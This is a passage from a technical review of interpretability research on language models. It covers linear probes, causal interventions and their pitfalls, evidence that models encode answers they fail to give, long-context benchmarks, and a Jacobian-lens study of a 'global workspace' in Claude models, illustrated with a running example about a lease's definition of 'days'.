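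Lasri and colleagues found that a linear probe could read a noun's grammatical number almost perfectly at every layer of BERT. At the position of the hidden verb, the probe could read nothing at first, but the information built up over the first seven layers. They then used amnesic probing to remove number from one position and one layer at a time. Removing it from the noun hurt BERT's choice of verb only up to layer 8, while removing it from the verb's position hurt only after layer 9. By then the information had moved to the verb's position, and the copy in the noun's state was still readable but no longer needed for this task.

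They also found that BERT encodes grammatical number differently for nouns and verbs. Removing the directions that encode verb number from a noun's representation did not hurt BERT's performance, and neither did removing the noun directions from the representation at the verb's position. Someone who trained a probe on verbs and applied it to nouns might therefore wrongly conclude that BERT did not use the number of nouns.

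To find how the information got from the noun to the verb, they blocked attention to the noun. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun across a range of layers, accuracy fell by at most about 10 points. When they stopped every token from attending to the noun, it fell by up to 40 points. Most of the information had therefore travelled through other words in the sentence.

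A researcher could use the same design for the lease, removing the definition from the model's representation of line 40 at early layers and of "days" on line 212 at later ones, to see where removal changes the answer. This would work only if the answer depended on the definition, so the researcher would need a question that the model gets right. Lasri and colleagues chose their task for this reason.

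### Features of a truth probe in Gemma

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly, showed it factual statements, and recorded whether it wrote "True" or "False". They analysed the probe with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384.

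They ranked these features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in each. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both lists, though that is more than the roughly two expected by chance.

Removing 16 features that ranked high in both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

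The gap was smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. There, 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. Some gap is unsurprising, since the shared features had to rank high for their influence on the output. But influence alone was also a poor guide to which features would flip answers, since the 16 features that ranked highest for it flipped only 5.4%.

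Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something that the model used, despite the paper's title. The team could not work out from the probe's weights alone which features were responsible. When they also took into account how active each feature was, removing 16 features was enough to flip 17.6%. In one test with shared features, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False" and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing these features did not make it more truthful. These results come from one layer of one model on one main task.

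### Steering that had no detectable effect in Pythia

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, reports a much starker separation. The experiment covered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. From 1,000 training steps onwards, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly in all 48 combinations. Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state at one place and compared the effect on the model's answer with the effect of adding random directions.

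In 43 of the 48 combinations, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, the edit pushed the answer the wrong way. The remaining combination showed a significant effect in the intended direction, but it had disappeared by the next checkpoint. About two of the 48 would fall outside two standard deviations by chance, so this single success is weak evidence. A replication on two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results.

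The early checkpoints are not very informative. After 1,000 steps, the 12-billion-parameter model's answers were barely better than guessing, so it probably had no working mechanism for the edit to influence. A probe that scores almost perfectly on a model that cannot yet do the task may be detecting something simple in the wording of the prompts. The later checkpoints are more informative because by then the largest model separated right from wrong answers quite well, yet the edit still had no detectable effect.

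The main weakness is that the conclusion depends on one kind of edit, a constant push along one direction at one place. If later layers read the variable from another position or along another direction, the push will have no effect even though the model uses the variable. Xun chose this edit because it can be identical for every model and checkpoint, and argues that anyone who expects a probe's direction to control a model should expect the most direct push along it to work. Larger pushes within the range tested had no effect either. Xun limits the conclusion to this kind of steering and leaves open whether trained interventions would succeed.

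*CausalGym* makes it hard to generalise from this study. It also used linear probes on Pythia models, but swapping along the probes' directions changed the output a great deal. The two studies used different tasks, and *CausalGym* selected the best position at each layer, so the results are compatible. In Pythia, a readable direction only sometimes controls the output, and a high probe score is not enough to tell when it does.

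### Removing too little or too much

Causal methods also have problems, several of which come from the probe. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that even under the most favourable conditions for learning only the intended concept, a probe still gave some weight to other features.

Suppose a model stores the definition of "days" in the first number of its state and the length of the lease in the second. If long leases usually define days as working days, a probe for the definition may learn the direction (0.8, 0.6), which mixes the two. Removing this direction from the state (3, 4) leaves (−0.84, 1.12). This removes most of the information about the length but leaves part of the information about the definition.

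An experiment that removes information from a model can miss that the model uses it if the removal is incomplete, or wrongly suggest that the model uses it if the removal damages other information. Elazar and colleagues found signs of incomplete removal in BERT. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could read it again, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The procedure had removed what a linear probe could read at that layer, and later layers rebuilt much of it from what remained.

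*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scoring both problems. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity (in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's) measures how well it leaves other properties alone. Both run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean gives the overall reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

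An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness of zero, so it scores zero.

Improving one score may lower the other, since more powerful interventions may remove a property more fully but also cause more collateral damage (*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, 2024). *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that achieved perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and scored higher on reliability than three older methods in all but one set of tests. However, these scores are measured with other probes, so even an intervention with perfect completeness could leave behind information that those probes cannot read.

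Defenders of causal methods can reply that good controls catch much of this. Lasri and colleagues used an especially good one, swapping the directions for nouns and verbs. Removing the verb directions from a noun changed the state without hurting performance, so removing the noun directions probably hurt performance because it removed the noun's grammatical number.

### Dormant pathways

Patching along one direction can also produce an effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network relies entirely on the third unit, because the first isn't connected to the output and the second is dormant, always holding zero.

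We now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between the first and second units. The states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). They differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changed only because the patch switched on the dormant second unit, though the result could be mistaken for evidence that we have found where the network stores x. If we instead replace the first two units completely, the state is (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

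The same thing can happen in a real language model. In a task where the model chooses the right name to complete a sentence, patching one direction inside an MLP reduced its preference for the correct name by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a figure of −8% for patching the entire MLP, so patching the direction had an effect that patching the whole component did not.

Researchers can check for this by removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patching along what is left, as the 2023 paper recommends. In the three-unit network, only the second unit remains, and since it holds zero in both runs, the effect disappears. Checking that the edit is small is not enough, because a swap along one direction is never larger than the full difference between two natural states, as *Whose Effect Is It?* points out. *Whose Effect Is It?* also mentions a published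 reply arguing that such effects can still be meaningful. They may be meaningful to someone who wants to control a model, but an effect through a dormant pathway is not evidence that the model used the information when it answered on its own.

### Redundant copies

Barez and colleagues warn that when a model has two copies of the same information, removing one can have little effect even if the model normally uses it. Lasri and colleagues found that blocking BERT's attention to the noun across layers 2 to 8 was very damaging, although their single-layer tests alone would have suggested that BERT did not need that attention.

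Researchers can remove several copies at once, which works when they have a good idea of where the copies are. Otherwise, 1,000 candidate places give 499,500 pairs to test, and the model may have more than two copies. If removing one copy has no effect, that is therefore evidence that the model did not need that copy for that output, but it does not show that the model did not use the information at all.

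### How free the mapping may be

Researchers use interventions to test hypotheses about what a network computes, such as Geiger and colleagues' hypothesis that one location stores the sum of the first two inputs. The test requires a map between the network's states and the quantities in the hypothesis, and most studies use a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions every network matches every algorithm, so a match is uninformative.

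The injectivity theorem helps to explain why. If a hidden state identifies the input, a complex enough map can recover the input from it and compute any subtotal, which makes it look as if the state stored that subtotal. The map can also translate a changed subtotal back into a state that produces the required output. The map then does the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Unrestricted probes have the same problem, which measures of usable information address by restricting the decoder.

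Even linear maps can mislead researchers who choose them for their effect on the output. Arora and colleagues tested distributed alignment search, a method that looks for the direction that makes patching work best. Of the methods they tested, it had by far the largest effects, with a score of 9.95 in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. But it also found effects in an untrained Pythia model, which could not have learned grammar.

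They therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions. The control task requires the model to switch between two unrelated words, "dog" and "give", instead of between "is" and "are". After they subtracted the score on this task, the search method scored 2.48 and the linear probes scored 3.79.

A probe's direction has the advantage of coming from the hidden states alone, without searching for an effect on the output. However, a linear probe may miss non-linear encodings, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Anyone who claims that a model used the definition on line 40 should therefore state what kind of map the experiment allowed and show that the same procedure finds nothing in an untrained model.

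## The view that models hold answers they do not give

A model may answer a question about a document wrongly because it lacked the information it needed or because it had the information and failed to use it. Several research groups argue that the second explains many wrong answers. They mean that the hidden state from which the model computes its answer already contains the right answer, often in readable form, while the model writes something else. Holding an answer in this sense is more than storing the document, which any model with full attention does because its key-value cache contains every line.

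### Facts in the middle of a long prompt

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) drew attention to the problem using two tasks. In one, a model had to answer a question using a single relevant document among many irrelevant ones. In the other, it had to look up a key's value in a long list. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), models did worst when the relevant item was in the middle of the input and better when it was near the beginning or end. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text and, on long inputs, often did better with the middle than with the start.

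Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, used the same two tasks to study a model's hidden states. Each prompt contained either 100 pairs of random 128-bit identifiers or 30 documents. For every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the relevant pair or document from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time for the pairs and 3.3% for the documents.

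In the lookup task, the probe on the best layer located the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong value or replied that the key was missing. With documents, the best probe was less accurate, but still more accurate than the model's own answers at every position. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and a Gemma model. Lu and colleagues call this pattern "know but don't tell".

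However, the probe's task was easier than the model's, because the probe only had to identify a position, while the model had to produce a value. Identifying one of 100 positions takes less than 7 bits, and each value is 128 bits long. The hidden state could therefore encode that pair 47 is the relevant one without encoding any of its value. Lu and colleagues partly concede this in their limitations section, where they call knowing a document's location and being able to cite from it "distinct but connected".

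Probes also needed more layers to locate items in the middle of the prompt. In tests with 35 to 50 documents, the model answered correctly less often when the probe did best at a later layer. This is only a correlation, but one plausible explanation is that if a model computes the location late, few layers remain in which an attention head could fetch the content. In that case, the answer never reached the relevant hidden state, and "know but don't tell" would be the wrong description.

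### Binding tasks with decoys

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* tests the claim more directly, because its probe has to produce the same word as the model. It uses two tasks:

- **Two keys.** The prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later sets KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each. The question asks for KEY1.
- **Reassigned key.** The prompt sets the same key to "alpha", then "beta", then "gamma", again with filler in between. The question asks for the first value.

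The answer is always one of about 50 short words, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

The paper distinguishes two ways to fail. The model may not enter "answer mode" at all, which means that its top-scoring token is not one of the 50 candidates. Or it may enter answer mode and choose the wrong candidate. Two differences between output scores show which of these has happened:

gate gap = score of the best candidate − score of the best other token

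value gap = score of the right candidate − score of the best wrong candidate

If "apple" scores 7, "banana" 9 and a line break 8, the gate gap is 1 and the value gap is −2, so the model outputs "banana". If the line break scores 10 instead, the gate gap is −1 and the model outputs a line break.

The paper reports that most errors in its hard settings are wrong candidates. This depends heavily on the filler, as the results for Qwen2.5-3B show:

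| Task | Filler | Filler tokens | Correct answers | Share of errors that are wrong candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two keys | With decoys | 256 | 10.7% | 65.0% |
| Two keys | With decoys | 512 | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| Two keys | One repeated token | 256 | 2.6% | 20.8% |
| Two keys | One repeated token | 512 | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Reassigned key | With decoys | 256 | 4.3% | 81.5% |
| Reassigned key | One repeated token | 256 | 2.0% | 19.3% |

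To cause wrong-candidate errors, the main experiments use filler with decoys, which repeats a wrong value 12 times. When the filler was a single repeated token, the same model usually failed to name any candidate.

Cases where a model fails to enter answer mode can also show that it held the answer. In a third task, the prompt set a single key once and then repeated a decoy word in the filler. At 256 tokens, Qwen answered only 24.0% of these questions correctly, but the right word outscored all the other candidates in 90.7% of trials. In nearly nine out of ten errors, the model's own scores therefore revealed the answer without a probe. At 512 tokens, the right word outscored the other candidates in only 29.4% of trials.

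The evidence on wrong-candidate errors comes from linear probes on Qwen2.5-3B. In the two-key task with 256 filler tokens, a final-layer probe identified the right word in 73.9% of the trials where the model had chosen a wrong one, compared with 8.3% for a middle-layer probe. With 512 filler tokens, the final-layer figure fell to 39.0%. In the reassigned-key task, it was 35.4% at 256 tokens and 12.4% at 512. Greater distance therefore seems to make the right answer harder for a probe to recover, as well as making the model less likely to give it.

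### Available and used information

The paper's routing efficiency is the share of the available information that reaches the model's choice. To estimate the information used, the paper applies Fano's inequality, which turns an error rate into a minimum amount of information. For M equally likely candidates and an error rate ε,

I_used ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). The first term is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the model's choice. The other two are the most that can remain afterwards. One may not know whether the choice is wrong and, if it is, which of the other M − 1 candidates is right.

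In the run with the 73.9% probe, the right word was Qwen's highest-scoring candidate in 25.5% of trials, so ε is 0.745. With 50 candidates, the inequality gives

3.912 − 0.568 − 0.745 × 3.892 ≈ 0.44

The paper reports this as 0.45 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) For the probe, ε is 0.261, and the same formula gives

3.912 − 0.574 − 0.261 × 3.892 ≈ 2.32

The two figures do not show that the model used about a fifth of the information available to it. The second is not a formal bound, as the paper acknowledges, because it covers only the trials where the model chose a wrong candidate. The formula assumes that all 50 words are equally likely to be the answer. The experimenters ensured this for the full set of trials, but the model may fail more often on some words than on others. In an extreme case, it might fail only when the answer is "apple" or "plum". The uncertainty about the answer in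 the failed trials would then be at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so no probe could extract 2.32 nats of information about it.

The published percentages allow a lower but sounder estimate. Qwen got 80% of all trials wrong. In 64.1% of these errors its answer was a wrong candidate, and the probe identified the right word in 73.9% of those cases. Even if the probe had failed on all the remaining trials, it would have been right in about 38% of all trials. The words are equally likely over all trials, so the formula applies and gives at least 0.83 nats, apart from sampling error.

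That is still more than 0.45, but both figures are minimums, so the difference between them does not prove that the model used less information than it had. A model that always answered with the word after the right one on a fixed list would score zero, yet anyone with the list could work out the right word from its answers. Qwen's errors were probably not that systematic. If they were mostly the decoy, which has no connection with the right word, they carried little information, and the model did use less than it had.

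### Patching and restating the fact

To locate the failure, the researchers used activation patching. They copied the output of one component at a time from a run with random filler, where the model answered correctly, into a run with decoys, where it failed, and measured how much of the right word's lost lead over its competitor each copy restored. Copying a single attention layer near the end of the network restored up to 18% of that lead in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 36% in Gemma-2-2B. Late attention seems to have delivered less of the right value in the first place in the failed runs.

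Copying the output of late MLPs from the successful run into the failed run often made the failure worse. In Qwen's last layer, it widened the gap between the two runs on the right word by 20%. The paper concludes that late MLPs corrupt the right answer and act as a bottleneck. I don't think this follows. If an MLP had been causing the failure, replacing its output with that of the successful run should have helped. The result suggests that Qwen's last MLP favoured the right word more in the failed run than in the successful one. Llama also fits the paper's account poorly, since copying in the output of its last MLP restored 7% of the difference.

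Restating the fact in the prompt greatly improved accuracy on the two-key task. With 1,024 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 questions correctly. When the prompt restated the true pairing every 128 tokens in the filler before the question, the model answered 399 correctly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 0% to 85.3% on the same task with 2,048 filler tokens. On the reassigned-key task with the same amount of filler, Llama reached only 0.3%, because it no longer entered answer mode.

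This shows that the models can do the task when the fact is nearby, but not that they held the answer when the fact was far away, because a model that had lost the fact completely would benefit just as much from reading it again. The paper describes two controls, one that inserts an irrelevant statement in the same format and one that inserts a restatement with the wrong value, but reports no results for either. Its probe results stop at 512 tokens, so they cannot show what Qwen held at 1,024.

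### A list of values without keys

The 73.9% also needs a better comparison than the 2% for random guessing. Suppose the hidden state lists the values in the prompt but not which key each belongs to. A probe that picked at random from "apple" and "banana" would be right half the time. With the three values of the reassigned key, it would be right a third of the time, barely below the actual probe's 35.4%.

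In the two-key task, the probe's accuracy of 73.9% is above the 50% expected from knowing the two words and guessing between them. However, the filler repeated the wrong word 12 times, so the hidden state could have distinguished the words by how often they occurred, without linking either to a key. With 512 filler tokens, the probe's accuracy was 39.0%, which is below that 50% baseline. The experiment therefore shows that the state contained information about the right word, but not that the model had matched it to KEY1.

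In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) largely answer this objection. They gave 16 open models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action, then 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The baseline for their probes was a random guess among the eight listed actions, which would be right 12.5% of the time. Fourteen of the models made enough errors to measure. On the questions these models got wrong, the probes' predictions were right 32.1% of the time on average, 19.6 percentage points above the baseline (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6).

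Another test kept the list exactly the same and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that read only a list of actions would score 12.5%, because the list never changes. The actual probes' outputs changed with the question, and they scored 49.6% on average. This average includes questions that the models answered correctly, so it does not directly show how the probes did on the errors. But a list of actions that aren't linked to nouns is a poor explanation for the probes' 32.1% accuracy on errors. Even a probe that could rule out the model's own wrong answer would have seven actions left and be right only 14.3% of the time.

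These figures also limit the claim. If the right action was fully readable in some errors and the probe guessed among the eight actions in the rest, an average accuracy of 32.1% would mean that the action was readable in about 22% of errors. Probe accuracy on the errors ranged from 7.7% in Pythia-410M to 65.3% in OPT-1.3B and tended to be higher in models that were better at the task. It fell to near the baseline in a version of the task where a later line overwrote an earlier pairing. If the last page of the lease amended the definition on line 40, a model that got the notice period wrong might never have formed the amended definition in readable form.

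Ravulapalli and colleagues then tried to repair the errors. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the hidden state towards the action the probe had read, which required no knowledge of the right answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by 16.8 points on average, and from 32.3% to 75.2% in Pythia-1.4B. Pushing in a random direction repaired far fewer errors.

The repair confirms that the probe had often read the right action and that the output depends on this layer. It doesn't show that the model was close to using what the probe read, because such a push can impose an answer on the model. Pushing towards the true answer repaired at least 88% of errors in six of the eight models. In a separate replication with a fixed layer and strength, pushing towards the probe's answer repaired at most 18.9% of errors in four small models outside the Pythia family.

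### Facts stored in the weights

So far the answer was always in the prompt. Models also answer questions from facts they learned in training, which they store in their weights. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows such a fact by how well it ranks possible answers:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

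The score can be based on the model's output, such as the probability that it would generate the answer, or on its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on its output.

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and its probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three pairs. When the researchers asked it whether each answer was correct, its replies ranked five pairs correctly. A linear probe on its hidden states ranked all eight correctly.

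The study tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe's average K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B, mainly because Llama was fairly good at judging answers when asked about them directly.

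For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. Sampling many answers and choosing the best is less useful when the right answer is missing from the sample. Choosing with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the missing right answers had been added by hand, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

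### Does the probe supply some of the knowledge?

The probe was a linear classifier trained on 2,000 other questions, so some of its success could come from its training rather than from the model. It probably didn't learn the facts from those questions, because Gekhman and colleagues removed any that also appeared in the test and took further steps to prevent overlap for relations such as marriage. Training on who wrote one book also doesn't help a linear classifier identify who wrote another. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model already answered correctly, so that it would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones and not just detect whether the model had learned about the subject.

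The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. Its positive examples were answers that matched the dataset's wording exactly, while its negative examples were sampled at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more erratic. In the 9% of cases, the right answer came from the dataset and all the other candidates came from the model. A probe that favoured the dataset's style would rank the right answer higher even if it could not detect that the answer was right. One could check this by adding a wrong answer from the same dataset, such as another author's name, and seeing how often the probe ranks it first.

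The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on 2,000 labelled examples, while the output scores used none. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but the study tested only three. A classifier trained on the same examples to combine those three scores might close part of the gap. I would therefore treat the 40% as an estimate of how much a trained probe gains from the hidden states, and only part of that gain as evidence of knowledge the model could not express.

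Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoid the problem by using no probe. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the text just before each fact. If a model could usually supply the missing name or date, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it, they counted the fact as encoded. They then asked four questions about the fact without this context. Two were in the original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two were in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at that club.

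GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, but as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly. The preceding text may also have made some answers easier to guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude such facts. But a gap remains under a more even comparison. GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its encoded facts on the direct questions alone, and 74% on the reverse ones.

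The difference between encoding a fact and recalling it is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Reasoning before answering helped models of this kind recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. It helped much less with facts they had not encoded, so the models were probably not just working out the answers from other facts.

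This is stronger evidence than the probe results are that some wrong answers come from failures of recall, because the model itself produced the missing fact in another context. It also suggests that the model may be able to express hidden knowledge, but only in response to the right prompt. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a related test that gives the model the first token of the right answer and lets it produce the rest. To check that the right token helps more than any plausible start would, it compares this cue with the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and equally likely beforehand.

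Training can also improve recall. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on a model's own rare correct answers makes it give those answers reliably, without teaching it new facts. The method works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer, so it may not help with answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

### How current models handle long inputs

Current models have become very good at finding facts in long texts, so the early results about facts in the middle of a prompt are a poor guide to them. One common test hides eight similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed scores near one million tokens of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, scored 100% between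 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and one million. In October, *LEAPS* (2026) found that commercial models scored close to the maximum on plain recall at 512,000 tokens.

Tasks that require a model to use what it finds are harder. On GraphWalks, a model must trace connections through a long list of links. The website Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on one version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million. *LEAPS* argues that even GraphWalks mainly tests recall. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models did well on several basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their performance dropped sharply as the tasks became more complex.

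Input length may now matter less than this kind of difficulty. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning over networks of facts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% whether the input had 200,000 or 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Agents that have to gather information had more trouble with length, at least in early 2026. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the tasks the same but gave agents more material to search, such as emails and spreadsheets. When the material grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 72.0% to 21.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 96.0% to 14.7%. The larger amount exceeded Claude's limit of 200,000 tokens, so some of its failures came from text it could no longer access. The agents also stopped exploring when there was a lot of material, so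 they may never have read some of what they needed. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The 300-line lease is very short by these standards, so a current model is unlikely to miss line 40 because of its position. It is harder for the model to recognise that a question about the notice period depends on a definition the question doesn't mention. *CL-bench* (2026) found that leading models still neglected or misapplied information in their context. The tenant's lawyer can test whether the model can find and read line 40, without access to the hidden states, by asking it how the lease defines "days". If it answers correctly, it left the definition out of its first answer for some other reason.

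## Whether only a small part of what is encoded is open to report and reasoning

A model that can quote the definition on line 40 when asked may still fail to use it when answering the question about the notice period. One possible explanation is that the model can report and silently reason with only some of the information in a hidden state, while the rest serves more routine work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that Anthropic's Claude models have such a division. It would select among the contents of a single hidden state, whereas attention selects among tokens.

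### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for contents that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. A small change to the hidden state at one token and one layer passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, reaches later tokens, so it shifts the final-layer states at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives measuring these shifts. Each entry is the change in one number of a final state per unit of change in one number of the earlier state.

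A Jacobian from a single prompt depends on what the model happens to be doing there. To find general tendencies, the researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, over every position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The result is one matrix for each layer ℓ. Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix stands in for all the remaining layers. The model's usual output step, a matrix W_U, then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

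lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens form a readout, a short list of words that the state tends to make the model output.

Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one token. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, J_ℓ has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), and W_U has the rows (1, 1) for "spider" and (1, −1) for "ant". The directions are then (4, 2) for "spider" and (2, −2) for "ant". Without the rescaling, the state (2, 1) gives a score of 10 for "spider" and 2 for "ant".

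An older method, the logit lens, applies the output step directly to the intermediate state, which works less well in earlier layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports an example from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, at the last word of "thud of a boot connecting with a sphere". The Jacobian lens assigned 54% to "football" and 23% to "soccer", while the logit lens returned a bracket and "bag", both with probabilities near zero.

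### What the J-space contains

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so enough token directions added together could produce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that one can build from positive amounts of only a few token directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest such mixture. (Barez and colleagues use the same term for the range of layers where the lens works best.)

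In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active above the level of random ones. They accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states, after subtracting what random directions would explain. This doesn't measure their share of the information in those states, because a number that hardly varies can still determine the answer.

The readouts made little sense in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they mostly gave the next token. In the layers between, they often contained words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In one test, Sonnet copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. The readout moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" over successive layers.

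Twenty-five active directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present after it had read the first few, including animals it had not yet reached. The animal words together evidently represented the category.

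### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether these contents affect the answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two token directions in the hidden states. For example, if the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap changes the state (3, 1, 5) to (1, 3, 5). This method doesn't require copying activations from a second run, as activation patching does.

They gave Sonnet the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and Sonnet answered 8. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, it answered 6. On 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, swapping the concept made the new concept's answer the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

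Swapping the unspoken concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "8". This suggests that the model computed the answer from the concept, and that the concept swap didn't work merely because the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8". Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, finds this persuasive overall. But he reports in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen 3.6 27B.

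A harder test asked whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest of it. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

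| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
| --- | --- |
| Token directions from the lens | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when it could not change the J-space, so it had been acting mainly through the J-space. This is the paper's best evidence that these directions have a special role in reasoning. The lens uses no information about two-step questions, so its construction did not guarantee this result.

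The researchers also tested whether several computations use the same direction. They swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes to 101.

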